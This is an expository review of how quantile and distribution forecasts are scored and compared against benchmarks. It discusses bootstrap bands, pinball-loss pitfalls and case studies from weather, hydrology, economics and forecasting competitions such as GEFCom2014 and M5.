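| 0 | 400 | 28% | 26% | 87% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 4% | 14% | 71% | 76% |
| 0.3 | 400 | 3% | 23% | 84% | 88% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0% | 9% | 58% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 0% | 15% | 77% | 82% |

Separate intervals failed almost completely, but the simultaneous bands were also too narrow when the scores were dependent. The bootstrap tends to underestimate the variance of dependent data. The Bonferroni band's extra width makes up for part of this, so Pohle and colleagues recommend it for time series. But with 399 relative improvements, 100 time points and a correlation of 0.6, even the Bonferroni band contained all the true values only 42% of the time. The simulations also favored the method because they used normal scores, which are symmetric. The bands will probably do worse with the skewed pinball losses at high quantile levels.

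### Models of the US economy with changing parameters

Pohle and colleagues used their bands to test whether economic models forecast better when their parameters can change over time. They compared two versions of a model that predicts US economic growth, inflation and the federal funds rate from recent values of all three. One version had changing parameters, and the other, the benchmark, had constant parameters. The test period covered the 116 quarters from 1991 to 2019, and the forecasts looked one to eight quarters ahead.

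| Relative improvement from changing parameters | Estimate | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecasts, all variables and horizons | 1.8% | −14.4% to 18% |
| Distribution forecasts, all variables and horizons | 6.2% | −2.3% to 14.7% |
| Mean forecasts, one quarter ahead, all variables | 13.4% | 0.3% to 26.5% |
| Distribution forecasts, one quarter ahead, federal funds rate | 33.2% | 16.3% to 50.2% |
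| Distribution forecasts, one quarter ahead, growth | 4.9% | −3.9% to 13.7% |

Neither overall improvement is significant. For the mean forecasts, the data are compatible with a large gain and with a loss almost as large, so reporting only "not significant" would leave out useful information. The gains are clearer at short horizons. For distribution forecasts of the three variables together, the improvement was about 15% one and two quarters ahead and remained significant up to three quarters ahead. Allowing for dependence between quarters roughly doubled the width of the separate intervals, and the simultaneous bands were considerably wider still. With 116 quarters and blocks of nine, each resample contains only 13 blocks, so the bands probably understate the uncertainty somewhat.

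### AI and physics-based weather forecasts

The second case study of Pohle and colleagues compares temperature forecasts for Europe in 2022, on a grid of 35,200 points and at 31 horizons from 6 to 186 hours ahead. The benchmark was the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points. The other model was Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model by Huawei that predicts a single value for each place and time. One version used a statistical method, EasyUQ, to turn these values into distributions based on past errors, and another ran the model from randomly perturbed starting points.

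Averaged over the grid, the EasyUQ version had a significantly lower CRPS than the physics-based ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead and a significantly higher one beyond about 150 hours, with no significant difference in between. The version with perturbed starting points performed as well as the ensemble only for the first 24 hours. The bands of the two versions did not overlap, so the difference between them was also significant. Bands can overlap even when the difference is significant, so when two methods share a benchmark, it is better to calculate the improvement of one over the other directly.

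Pohle and colleagues also mapped the improvement at each grid point. The gains were largest on coasts and in mountains, and the bands were wider over sea than over land. They call these maps exploratory because the theory assumes a long test period and a fixed number of comparisons, whereas the maps cover 35,200 grid points with only one year of weather.

A newer comparison uses ECMWF's AI ensemble, which became operational in July 2025. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) scored wind-speed forecasts from this ensemble and the physics-based one at 9,246 weather stations, 1 to 15 days ahead. They also corrected both ensembles with two statistical methods, one that fits a truncated normal distribution for each station and a flexible form of quantile regression that uses curves instead of straight lines. They averaged each day's scores over all stations, then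 resampled days in blocks of random length 2,000 times to compute 95% intervals for the relative improvements.

Without correction, the AI ensemble's CRPS was 4.6% worse than the physics-based ensemble's one day ahead and 3.7% worse ten days ahead. After correction, the gap shrank to less than 3% at one day and almost nothing at ten. At the 0.95 quantile, all the corrected forecasts had a pinball loss more than 30% lower than climatology's one day ahead, and the improvement remained significant up to day 8. Quantile regression did better than the normal distribution at the 0.05 quantile for every horizon. At the 0.95 quantile, it tended to do worse at first but was significantly better after day 7.

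These are separate intervals for 15 horizons and six quantile levels, so some of the marginal results are probably due to chance. The test period was only 79 days in one autumn. The thousands of stations do not make up for this, because they share the same weather systems.

Kocsis and Baran also ran a Diebold-Mariano test at each station. One day ahead, after correction with the normal distribution, the two ensembles differed significantly at 25% of the stations, and the physics-based one was better at 71% of these. Ten days ahead, they differed significantly at 16% of the stations, and each was better at about half of these. Kocsis and Baran tested each direction at the 5% level, so about 10% of stations should show a difference by chance, and probably more because the days are not independent. The day 10 results are therefore weak evidence that either ensemble is better at any particular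 station. In the tropics, however, the corrected AI forecasts were significantly better at more stations than the physics-based ones were, at every horizon. The overall average hardly reflects this, because 81% of the stations are north of the tropics. For such cases, Akgun and colleagues propose a test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate in every group of series and not just on average.

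### How many outcomes reach the tail

At level 0.975, the expected number of exceedances is about 9 in one year of daily data and 18 in two. Even if the days are independent, chance alone makes the count vary between roughly 4 and 15 in one year and between 10 and 27 in two. Clustered exceedances, such as those from a single heatwave, make it vary more.

So few exceedances leave a wide margin of error. If the outcome is normal, both methods are close to correct, and their daily losses have a correlation of 0.9, the 95% margin for the relative improvement at a single gauge at level 0.975 is about 6 percentage points either way after one year and 4.2 after two. At the median it is 2.5 after two years. Halving the margin takes four times as many days, so a gauge would need eight years of test data to bring the margin at level 0.975 down to about 2 points.

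Pooling more gauges reduces the margin of error less when their score differences are correlated. With 54 independent gauges, the two-year margin at level 0.975 would fall from 4.2 points to 0.6, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would fall only to 2.3. A pooled improvement of 2% at that level could then easily be chance, although the same improvement at the median would be significant.

At more extreme levels, the Diebold-Mariano test may rarely detect real differences between forecasts. Bauer simulated a bank that should have forecast the 1% quantile of its returns but forecast the 2.5% quantile instead, which understates its risk. The test detected the error in 5% of samples with one year of daily returns, 37% with four years and 81% with ten. Bauer also compared a correct, heavy-tailed model with a normal one. With four years of returns, the correct model scored significantly better in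 42% of samples at the 10% quantile but in only 5% at the 1% quantile. At such levels, "no significant difference" usually means that the test period was too short to tell.

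## Comparisons with a quantile regression benchmark on real series

The true quantiles of real series are unknown, so researchers can only compare methods by their scores. Linear quantile regression is harder to beat in some fields than in others. Only one of four machine-learning algorithms beat it in forecasting daily water demand in Patras. Over 511 US river basins, a plain average of six algorithms beat it by up to about 3.5%. In forecasts of economic growth, a simple volatility model did at least as well as quantile regression.

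### Daily water demand in Patras

Papacharalampous and Langousis compared four algorithms with linear quantile regression at the 54 gauges in Patras, one day ahead:

- linear boosting, which builds a weighted sum of the predictors in many small steps;
- generalised random forests, which combine many decision trees;
- gradient boosting machines, which add up many small trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it;
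- a neural network with a single hidden node.

They also tested combining the five algorithms' forecasts, including the benchmark's, by taking their mean or median for each day and level.

Linear boosting had the best mean and median relative improvement across the gauges. The two combinations came close. The forests, the boosted trees and the neural network all did worse than the benchmark. The paper charts the percentages and describes only the order of the methods in its text.

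The combinations did well although three of their five members scored worse than the benchmark. For the mean, this is partly because the pinball loss is convex, so the loss of an average forecast is never higher than the average of the separate losses. If two methods forecast 14 and 18 at level 0.9 and the outcome is 15, their losses are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The mean forecast, 16, has a loss of only 0.1. If both forecasts are on the same side of the outcome, the loss of the mean forecast equals the average of the two losses. The median of several forecasts has no such guarantee, but a single extreme forecast affects it less than it affects the mean.

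### Why trees can't follow a trend

Papacharalampous and Langousis attribute the result to trends in the flows, though in the published version they write more cautiously of shifts "and perhaps trends". A repaired leak or a valve that reroutes the supply might cause a shift, and new houses might cause a trend.

A decision tree sorts the training days into groups using yes-or-no questions about the predictors, such as whether yesterday's flow was above 11. It forecasts a new day from the training outcomes in that day's group. Suppose the flow at a gauge stayed between 6 and 12 during training, and the district then grew until the flow was around 15. After a day at 15, the tree puts the new day in its top group, with the training days that followed flows above 11. If the 0.9 quantile of that group is 12, the tree's 0.9 quantile forecast is 12, and it would be the same after a day at 20 or 50.

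A linear model that has learned "yesterday's flow plus 1" forecasts 16. If the outcome is 15, the linear model's loss is 0.1 and the tree's is 2.7. When demand falls below the training range, the tree's forecasts are too high, which adds little to its loss at level 0.9 but a lot at level 0.1.

*Multi-site learning for hydrological uncertainty prediction* (El Ouahabi, Bourgin and colleagues, 2026) states that the forecasts of a quantile random forest can't exceed the highest value in the training sample. A forest has this limit because it weights the training outcomes. Boosted trees can forecast slightly above that value, but their forecasts are also constant beyond the outermost split thresholds. The neural network's single hidden node usually applies an S-shaped function, which also flattens out at both ends.

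The study's design made this weakness matter more. The researchers trained each method once, on the first half of the record, and tested it on all of the second half. At a gauge with a steady trend, the trees' forecasts would have got worse month by month. A utility could refit its models every month so that the trees learned from recent outcomes. It could also train them to forecast the change since yesterday and add that change to yesterday's flow, which would let the forecasts follow the flow to any level. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against using trees in this particular way than against using them for water demand in general.

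The researchers think trends probably explain why the trees do worse than the benchmark, and the data could test this. If they are right, the trees should score little or no worse than the benchmark at gauges where the second half of the record stays within the range of the first.

### Why boosting beat plain quantile regression

Trends can't explain why linear boosting beat linear quantile regression, since both forecast a weighted sum of the predictors and can follow a trend equally well. The two differ in how they find the weights. Linear quantile regression picks the weights with the lowest training loss. Linear boosting starts from a constant forecast and repeats these steps:

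1. Mark each training day with τ if the outcome is above the current forecast and with τ − 1 if it is below.
2. For each predictor separately, fit a line to these marks.
3. Choose the predictor whose line fits best and add a small fraction of that line to the forecast.

If the researcher stops after a limited number of rounds, many predictors have little or no weight. The training loss is higher than that of linear quantile regression, but the forecasts follow less of the noise.

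With 52 predictors, noise matters a great deal. At a gauge with 730 training days, linear quantile regression estimates 53 coefficients at each level, including the intercept, but only about 18 training days should exceed the true 0.975 quantile. The next table gives approximate figures for an idealised gauge, where the linear form is correct, the days are independent, and the predictors and errors are normal.

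| Level | Increase in expected loss from estimating 53 coefficients | Share of new days above the forecast | Share if the forecast were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.975 | 40% | 7% | 2.5% |

Data from the real gauges are less regular, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude. Still, a rival that avoided half of this excess loss would show a clear improvement at the outer levels without modelling water demand any better. If the benchmark used only the flows of the previous seven days, it would have 8 coefficients, and the excess loss at level 0.975 would fall to about 4%. It would lose whatever the weather variables contribute but might well be harder to beat, so giving a benchmark every available predictor may weaken it.

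### What the agreement of mean and median shows

Linear boosting led on both the mean and the median, so its lead does not depend on which one is used. Its good mean also makes bad failures at several gauges unlikely, while a good median alone would not rule them out.

The agreement between the mean and median improvements does not show that linear boosting was the best method at most gauges. Suppose method A improves on the benchmark by 1%, 5% and 12% at three gauges, and method B by 2%, 6% and 0%. Method A has the better mean (6% against 2.7%) and the better median (5% against 2%), but B does better at two of the three gauges. Papacharalampous and Langousis write that the results "mostly" favour linear boosting, so another method may have done better at some gauges and levels.

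The agreement between the two figures is not a replication, because both summarise the same scores from one city, with one set of weather and one split of the record. If the city's demand shifted around the middle of that record, the linear methods would have had an advantage at many gauges for the same reason. Other data are needed to judge how linear boosting ranks elsewhere, and on US rivers it did much worse.

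### River flow in 511 US basins

Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Hydrological Post-Processing at Scale*, tested nearly the same algorithms on daily river flow in 511 US basins that people have hardly altered. They used GR4J, an existing four-parameter model that turns rainfall into river flow, to make a single best guess for each day. The quantile methods then forecast the error of that guess, a procedure called post-processing.

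Of the 34 years of data, they used 1980 to set the model's initial water stores and 1981 to 1991 to choose its parameters. They trained the quantile methods on the model's errors from 1992 to 2002 and tested them on 2003 to 2013, about 4,000 days per basin. GR4J received the observed rainfall even in the test period, so the scores measure how well the methods describe the model's errors. A real flood forecast would also include errors from the rainfall forecast.

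The benchmark was linear quantile regression with two predictors, the model's flow for the same day and the day before. The researchers also gave every method a third and a fourth predictor from earlier days. They scored the forecasts at 17 quantile levels from 0.005 to 0.995 and reported the median relative improvement across the basins. The outer intervals in the table are those with a stated coverage of 90% or more.

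| Method | Result against linear quantile regression |
|---|---|
| Average of all six algorithms | Better at every level except 0.005 and 0.0125 |
| Neural networks | Better at every level except 0.005 and 0.0125, but with failures in 10 basins |
| Random forests (two versions) | As good as the average of all six, or better, at levels 0.3 to 0.8, but poor on the outer intervals |
| Boosted trees | Better only at levels 0.4 to 0.8 |
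| Linear boosting | Mostly worse |

The average of the six algorithms did best overall, improving on the benchmark by at most about 3.5%. For the outer intervals, it improved the interval score by between 1.5% and 2.5%, and the benchmark beat most of the single algorithms. The benchmark was also by far the fastest method, whereas the average needed more than ten times the computing time of the forests.

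The trees do better here than in Patras, at least in the middle of the distribution, probably because they forecast the error of GR4J rather than the flow itself. If the river rises after heavy rain, GR4J's forecast rises too, and the trees only have to estimate how far off that forecast might be. Extreme errors can still be larger than any in the training period, which Papacharalampous and colleagues suggest is why the trees did poorly at the outer intervals.

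Linear boosting won in Patras but did worse than linear quantile regression here. Estimating the benchmark's three coefficients from 4,000 training days raises its expected loss by well under 1% in the idealised setting described above, so boosting had almost nothing to gain by limiting overfitting. Boosting's 97.5% and 99% intervals were also wider than the benchmark's. The contrast fits the view that linear boosting won in Patras because the benchmark there had too many predictors, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

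Judging intervals by their width is risky, as the results for boosted trees show. With three predictors, their 90% intervals were 9.25% narrower than the benchmark's in the median basin, and they had the narrowest intervals overall. But their coverage was the furthest from the stated level for most intervals, and their interval scores were worse than the benchmark's at 60% coverage and above.

### Scores on high-flow days

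The researchers also divided the test days of each basin into 100 groups by observed flow and scored the methods within each group. Linear quantile regression mostly scored best for the highest quarter of flows, and the forests for the lower half. An operator might conclude that it is better to use linear quantile regression for floods and forests for low-flow days.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the groups depend on the outcome being forecast. On days when the flow turned out very high, a method scores well by forecasting high values, whether or not the information available beforehand pointed to a flood. Selecting days by outcome is an extreme case of the outcome-dependent weights that make a consistent score inconsistent. The operator doesn't know in the morning which group the day will belong to. Grouping the days by GR4J's prediction, which is available in advance, would avoid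 the problem and answer the operator's question.

### Ten failures that the median hides

The neural networks failed in 10 of the 511 basins, probably because the fitting went wrong. The relative increases in the width of their intervals ran into the thousands. Papacharalampous and colleagues note that these failures do not affect the median improvements they report, but would affect the mean.

If a method cuts the loss by 2% in 501 of 511 basins but doubles it in the other 10, the mean improvement is about zero. If its loss in those 10 basins is 20 times the benchmark's, the mean improvement is −35%. The median improvement is 2% in both cases. The neural networks' median improvement on linear quantile regression is modest, but their mean improvement could be large and negative.

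There is a good argument for the median in this case. An interval many times wider than the benchmark's can be detected before the outcome is known, so an automatic check could replace it with the benchmark's interval. With that rule, the mean improvement in the example would be 1.96%. But the method under test is then the neural network together with the check. The network should not be used without the check, so all scores, including the median, should come from a run that includes it.

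### Combining quantile regression with forests

Since the forests did well in the middle of the distribution and linear quantile regression at the edges, it is natural to combine them. *Hydrological post-processing using stacked generalization of quantile regression algorithms* (Tyralis, Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2019) does so for 511 US basins, again with GR4J. Its method, stacking, takes a weighted sum of the two methods' forecasts and chooses the weights that minimise the interval score. The weights are usually chosen on data that neither method was trained on, because otherwise a forest that had overfitted its training days would get too much weight.

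Stacking did significantly better than either method alone. Its advantage over the equal-weight average was smaller, which is a common finding. Good weights can improve on equal ones, but error in estimating them offsets part of the gain. At high quantile levels, where few outcomes are informative, the error may offset all of the gain.

Another way to help forests is to train them on more rivers. El Ouahabi and colleagues did this with 564 French basins, training forests on errors from 1990 to 2004, tuning them on 2005 to 2009, and testing them on 2010 to 2021. They compared separate forests for each basin with 15 regional forests and one national forest. A forest trained on many basins has seen a wider range of errors, so it can predict larger ones. Training on many basins helped most during high flows and where a basin's own record was too uninformative, provided that the descriptions of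 each basin, such as its climate and geology, were well chosen.

The study compared the pooled forests only with local forests and a nearest-neighbour method, so it doesn't show whether they would beat linear quantile regression. But it suggests that the ranking at the outer quantile levels depends on training each method on one site at a time, as in Patras. Pooling should help the forests more, because a linear model fitted to one site can already extrapolate.

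### Floods beyond the training record

Linear quantile regression can extrapolate beyond the predictor values in its training data, but not to quantile levels too extreme for the amount of data. In the study of 180 US basins described earlier, Tyralis and Papacharalampous fitted it to only two years (730 days) of data in each basin.

With 730 training outcomes, at most 730 × (1 − τ) of them can lie above the fitted line. This bound is less than 1 at every level τ above 0.9987, so the line must lie on or above every training outcome. Among such lines, the method picks the one with the lowest average, whatever the level. The fits at 0.9990 and 0.9999 are therefore the same line, although the true quantiles can be far apart.

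Tyralis and Papacharalampous used a method called extremal quantile regression to get past this limit. It fits ordinary quantile regressions at high levels that the data still support, and measures how quickly the fitted quantiles grow as the level approaches 1. The growth rate is summarised by the extreme value index γ, and a higher γ means a heavier tail. The method then extrapolates from a supported level τ₀ to the extreme level τ:

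quantile at τ = [(1 − τ₀) ÷ (1 − τ)]^γ × quantile at τ₀.

The median γ over the basins was about 0.2. With that value, going from level 0.99 to level 0.9999 multiplies the quantile by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. If the flow exceeds 10 on one day in a hundred, it should exceed 25 on one day in ten thousand.

At level 0.9999, the extrapolated forecasts were typically 50% to 60% higher than those of linear quantile regression, whichever of three rainfall-runoff models supplied the best guess.

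Tyralis and Papacharalampous chose not to score these forecasts with the pinball loss, warning that it could wrongly favour linear quantile regression. With 731 test days per basin, there is a 93% chance that no day exceeds the true 0.9999 quantile, and on days when the observation exceeds neither forecast, the lower forecast has the lower loss. They also cite a proof that scoring rules can't assess certain properties of a distribution's tail. That proof is less relevant here, because the pinball loss at level 0.9999 is consistent for that quantile and the obstacle is the shortage of data.

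Pooling the basins would help a little, since about 13 days over all 180 basins and two years should exceed a correct forecast at level 0.9999. If 100 days exceeded the forecasts of linear quantile regression and 15 exceeded the extrapolated ones, that would be fair evidence for the extrapolation, even if a few large storms caused most of the exceedances. The ratio between the two forecasts shows only that they differ. The argument that the higher one is right relies on extreme value theory and on the assumption that river flows have heavy tails. Tyralis and Papacharalampous support this assumption with an earlier analysis in which yearly flow extremes had heavy tails in most US basins.

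### Satellite rainfall and the median loss

Satellites estimate rainfall everywhere, but less accurately than gauges on the ground, so researchers correct the satellite values by learning from places that have both. Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues (2025), in *Combinations of distributional regression algorithms with application in uncertainty estimation*, compared 17 ways of doing this that produce quantile forecasts. Their data were 91,623 monthly rainfall totals from 1,421 US gauges between 2001 and 2015, with satellite estimates from nearby grid points and each gauge's elevation as predictors.

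The benchmark here was the quantile of the rainfall totals in the training data, the same for every place and month. Linear quantile regression was used instead to combine the quantile forecasts of several other models, with weights learned from data. Any method that can distinguish wet months from dry ones should beat the benchmark, so the percentages are not comparable with improvements over linear quantile regression.

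To score the whole distribution, the study summed each forecast's pinball losses at 17 quantile levels and averaged the sums over the test set. To score each level separately, it divided the forecast's median loss over the test set by the benchmark's median loss. Taking a median over individual outcomes changes which forecast scores best, and for rainfall the change is drastic.

Suppose monthly rainfall follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 mm, so low totals are common and very high ones are rare. The shortest range that holds half of all months runs from 0 to 69 mm. The forecast with the lowest median loss at level τ is then τ × 69 mm.

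| Level | True quantile | Forecast with the lowest median loss | Months above that forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 mm | 35 mm | 71% |
| 0.9 | 230 mm | 62 mm | 54% |
| 0.9875 | 438 mm | 68 mm | 50% |

At level 0.9, the median loss is 17.6 for the true quantile and 6.2 for the forecast of 62 mm, so ranking by median loss puts the 62 mm forecast first, even though rain exceeds it in more than half of all months. The mean loss ranks the two correctly, with 23.0 for the true quantile and 49.8 for the 62 mm forecast.

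None of the 17 methods was designed to minimise the median loss, so their forecasts were nowhere near this bad, and Papacharalampous and colleagues found their coverage fairly close to the stated levels. The ranking at high levels is still unreliable. The test set held about 30,500 totals, of which roughly 380 should exceed a correct forecast at level 0.9875. Those 380 are the evidence on whether the forecast was high enough, but the size of their losses doesn't affect the median. The median depends on how far the forecast lies above the total in ordinary months, so it favours methods with lower forecasts. In the exponential example, the median loss also favours forecasts that are too low at low levels. At level 0.1 the true quantile is 11 mm, but the forecast with the lowest median loss is 7 mm.

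The best method differed between the two summaries. A stacked combination of four models, two based on smooth curves and two on forests, had the lowest mean loss over all levels. A stacked combination of just the two curve-based models had the lowest median loss at the three highest levels but ranked seventh overall. At the two lowest levels, a single forest-based model had the lowest median loss but ranked eighth overall. Part of this difference is probably real, since different methods suit different parts of the distribution, and models that assume a particular shape for the distribution can extrapolate into the upper tail where forests can't. But the reader can't tell how much comes from the methods and how much from using the median instead of the mean. Reporting mean losses at each level would settle this and require no new forecasts.

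The overall ranking is based on the mean and is more trustworthy. The simplest models, whose parameters were weighted sums of the predictors, did clearly worse than those that used curves or forests, which the researchers took as a sign that nonlinear methods may have an advantage. The opposite result in Patras may come from how the data were split. In the rainfall study, the researchers assigned the monthly totals at random to training and testing, so most test months had training months from the same gauge and from neighbouring gauges in the same season. In such a test, trees have no trend to follow and few values outside the range of their training data. This suits a study of filling gaps in a rainfall map, but it is a poor guide to forecasting next year's rainfall.

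### Economic growth, where quantile regression is the challenger

In macroeconomics, quantile regression is the newer method, tested against simpler benchmarks rather than serving as the benchmark. Economists measure how bad growth could get by a low quantile of future growth, often the 5% quantile, which they call growth-at-risk. Many estimate it with linear quantile regression, using measures of financial stress as predictors, on the theory that tight credit makes a deep recession more likely while hardly changing the chance of a boom.

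Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared it with GARCH models in 24 countries. A GARCH model ignores financial conditions and forecasts how variable growth will be from how variable it has been. In its most common version, the variance forecast is

next variance = ω + α × (latest surprise)² + β × (latest variance),

where the surprise is the difference between actual and expected growth, and ω, α and β are constants estimated from past data. A shock raises the forecast variance, which then declines gradually. The 5% quantile is the expected growth minus a multiple of the forecast standard deviation.

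Brownlees and Souza found that the two approaches performed similarly out of sample, and that the GARCH models were, if anything, more accurate. This suggests that financial conditions added little information beyond recent volatility.

The short records are a plausible reason. Forty years of quarterly data contain 160 observations, of which about eight fall below the 5% quantile. The coefficients of a linear quantile regression at that level depend mostly on those eight quarters and the few close to the fitted line. The GARCH model is estimated from the size of all 160 forecast errors and assumes that the distribution keeps its shape while its width changes. If that assumption is roughly right, the GARCH model uses a short record much more efficiently. If financial stress stretches only the lower tail, quantile regression could forecast better with enough data, but a single country has too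 few recessions to show it. Using 24 countries adds less information than their number suggests, because the 2008 financial crisis hit most of them within a few quarters of each other.

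## Forecasting competitions and public health forecast hubs

In the comparisons on water demand, river flow and economic growth, the researchers who tested the methods also chose the data, the benchmark and how to summarise the scores. In competitions and forecast hubs, an organiser sets the scoring rule and outsiders submit forecasts before they can see the outcomes, so nobody can tune a method to the test data. The organiser still has to choose how to summarise the scores, and in a 2014 energy competition that choice decided which of two teams came first.

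### The 2014 energy forecasting competition

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) had separate tracks for electricity load (the demand on a utility's network), electricity prices, wind power and solar power. *Energy Forecasting* (Hong, Pinson and colleagues, 2020) reports that load forecasters had not formally adopted proper scores for probabilistic forecasts before the competition. Teams submitted 99 quantiles, at levels 0.01 to 0.99, for every hour. The score was the unweighted average of the pinball losses over all levels and hours, as Hyndsight's *Global energy forecasting competitions* explained during the competition.

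In the load track, teams forecast the hourly load of an anonymous US utility one month ahead. *gefcom2014 load forecasting data* (Hong, 2017) describes 15 rounds. In the first, teams received 69 months of past load and 117 months of temperatures. Three rounds were for practice, and the other 12 covered the months of 2011. Teams had no weather forecasts, so their quantiles had to allow for uncertainty about temperature as well as load.

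The benchmark was weak because it used the previous year's load as the forecast at all 99 quantile levels, as Haben and Giasemidis (2016), whose team came fourth, report in *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression*. The average pinball loss of such a forecast is half its absolute error. If the previous year's load had been the correct median and the errors normal, adding the right spread around it would have cut the benchmark's loss by 29%.

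### How the organiser rated the teams

Hong (2014) defined a team's rating as a weighted average of its 12 relative improvements over the benchmark:

rating = Σ (w ÷ 78) × (1 − team's loss in round w ÷ benchmark's loss in round w), for w from 1 to 12.

The weights add up to 1, and the last round counts 12 times as much as the first. Hong wanted to favour teams that improved their methods during the competition and to reduce the effect of missing or faulty entries in the first few weeks.

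The competition's design specified a trimmed mean of the scores as the summary. Hong replaced it with the rating after the 12 scored rounds had ended, because a trimmed mean ignores that scores vary more in some rounds than in others. The loss function had been fixed in advance.

*Probabilistic energy forecasting through quantile regression in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Pernigo, Sen and Baroli, 2024) lists the loss of each leading team in each round, so readers can summarize the losses in other ways. The top two teams, Tololo and Adada, both came from the research division of the French utility EDF.

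| Summary | Tololo (first) | Adada (second) | Better team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rating | 50.8% | 49.8% | Tololo |
| Mean improvement, equal weights | 48.6% | 48.7% | Adada |
| Median improvement | 45.2% | 43.7% | Tololo |
| Pooled improvement | 51.8% | 52.2% | Adada |
| Geometric improvement | 50.1% | 50.1% | Tie |
| Rounds with the lower loss | 8 | 4 | Tololo |

Adada's biggest lead over Tololo was in the second round, with a loss of 10.1 against 12.5, but that round had less than 3% of the weight in the official rating. Tololo did better in most of the later rounds. It would also have won under a trimmed mean that dropped each team's best and worst rounds, so Hong's change probably did not affect first place. It may have affected third and fourth place. The official rating put Jingrui Xie, who competed alone, just ahead of Haben and Giasemidis, 48.9% to 48.5%, but Haben and Giasemidis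 had a lower average loss (7.83 against 7.96) and would also have finished ahead under the trimmed mean.

None of these gaps is large relative to chance variation. The difference between Tololo's and Adada's improvements had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points from round to round, so the one-point gap in their ratings has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The benchmark's failures also affected the rating. Haben and Giasemidis note that December 2010 seems to have been unusually cold, and the benchmark for December 2011 repeated that month's load. The benchmark's loss was 34.1 in December 2011, compared with 6.4 in October. All the leading teams therefore improved on it by about 70% to 75% in December, the round with the most weight. Dividing by such a large loss also reduced the effect of differences between teams, so one extra unit of loss lowered a team's rating by 0.45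 points in December, compared with 2 points in October.

### Missed rounds and repeated entries

When a team missed a round, Hong took its second-worst rank from its valid rounds and gave it the score of the team that held that rank in the missed round. A team with ranks of 3, 5, 2 and 9 would get the score of the fifth-placed team. Further rules kept the substitute score from falling below the benchmark in some cases. Teams lost little by missing one round, but could not gain by skipping the hard ones. Hong (2014), in *Inside Leaderboard*, also excluded teams that missed more than three entries that beat the benchmark.

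Hong counted each team's first valid entry in a round, whereas the competition website showed each team's best entry. Counting the best entry would reward teams for submitting many variants and keeping whichever scored best. A utility can't choose its forecast of next month's load this way, because it must choose before the load is known.

### How a simple quantile regression would have ranked

Haben and Giasemidis developed a linear quantile regression during the competition and later calculated what it would have scored in all 12 rounds. It had a separate model for each hour of the day, and its only predictors were a trend and yearly and half-yearly sine waves. It used no temperatures and only 500 days of past data. Its rating would have been 48.7%, between the third- and fourth-placed teams and about two percentage points below the winner. Choosing the best entry in every round with hindsight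 would have given 54.2%.

The figure for the quantile regression also benefits from hindsight, because Haben and Giasemidis designed the model after seeing the early rounds. But it suggests that most of the winner's 50.8% came from the benchmark being weak. The winning entry also used linear quantile regression. According to *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression* (2017), the team that won both the load and the price tracks first fitted additive models, which add up a smooth curve for each predictor, and then used the fitted curves as predictors in a linear quantile regression at each quantile level.

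*Lasso estimation for GEFCom2014 probabilistic electric load forecasting* (2016) reports an average loss of 8.05 for another simple model, a regression benchmark called Vanilla, compared with 15.58 for the official benchmark. Tololo's average loss of 7.51 is 52% below the official benchmark's but only 7% below Vanilla's. The team that finished eighth had a higher average loss than Vanilla.

A linear quantile regression can also be a very weak benchmark if its predictors are unsuitable. Pernigo and colleagues trained four methods on the Swiss national load of 2021 and tested them on 2022. The average pinball loss over nine quantile levels, scaled by the average load, was 0.080 for linear quantile regression and about 0.025 each for boosted trees, forests and a kernel method that fits flexible curves. The kernel method's relative improvement over linear quantile regression was 69%. The predictors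 included the hour and the month, apparently as plain numbers. A linear model can then only forecast a load that rises or falls steadily from midnight to 11 p.m., while the other methods can fit the daily peaks. Haben and Giasemidis avoided this problem by fitting each hour separately.

The price track had 14 teams and used the same rating formula. The central forecast seems to have mattered less there than the spread around it. *Creating Probabilistic Forecasts from Arbitrary Deterministic Forecasts using Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) used a neural network to turn single-number forecasts from a random forest and a linear regression into distributions. The two versions would have rated 65.9% and 65.7%, both good enough for fourth place. These scores were also calculated after the competition, when the researchers could see how earlier entrants had approached the task.

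### Shop sales in the M5 competition

The M5 uncertainty competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran in 2020, asked for forecasts of daily sales at the US retailer Walmart. There were 42,840 series, of which 30,490 were sales of a single product in a single store and the rest were totals, such as all sales in one state. Teams forecast nine quantiles, from level 0.005 to level 0.995, for each of the next 28 days. The organisers scored them as follows:

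1. Average the pinball loss over the 28 days, for each series and level.
2. Divide it by the average absolute change in sales from one day to the next in the series' past. This is the error of a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales.
3. Average the result over the nine levels.
4. Take a weighted average over the series, with weights proportional to each series' recent sales in dollars.

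The scale and the weights came from the training period, so the score stayed proper. The organisers also gave each of the 12 levels of aggregation the same total weight, so total sales over all the stores counted as much as the 30,490 single-product series combined. A team could do very well by forecasting the totals accurately, even if its forecasts for single products were ordinary.

Most later analyses of the data use only the 30,490 single-product series and weight them equally. This makes their question closer than the competition's to that of a stock manager who has to set an order for every product. Many of these products sell nothing on most days, and Corani and colleagues report that the average gap between days with sales in these data is 6.2 days. The manager can use a high quantile to estimate how much stock will cover an occasional spike in demand.

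### Products for which the summaries disagree

Corani and colleagues describe two studies of these series in which the mean and another summary gave conflicting results at high quantile levels. Evangelos Spiliotis and colleagues (2021) compared many methods, including a static Poisson forecast, which issues the same distribution for every future day. Its average rank was competitive at the high levels, but its mean scaled score was worse than those of most of its rivals. Ivan Svetunkov and John Boylan (2023) found that a negative binomial model was among the best at the 99th percentile by the mean but among the worst by the median.

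A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so if a product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution and average one unit, their variance is 1. A negative binomial distribution with the same mean can have a larger variance and gives more probability to days with unusually high sales. Its high quantiles are therefore at or above the Poisson's.

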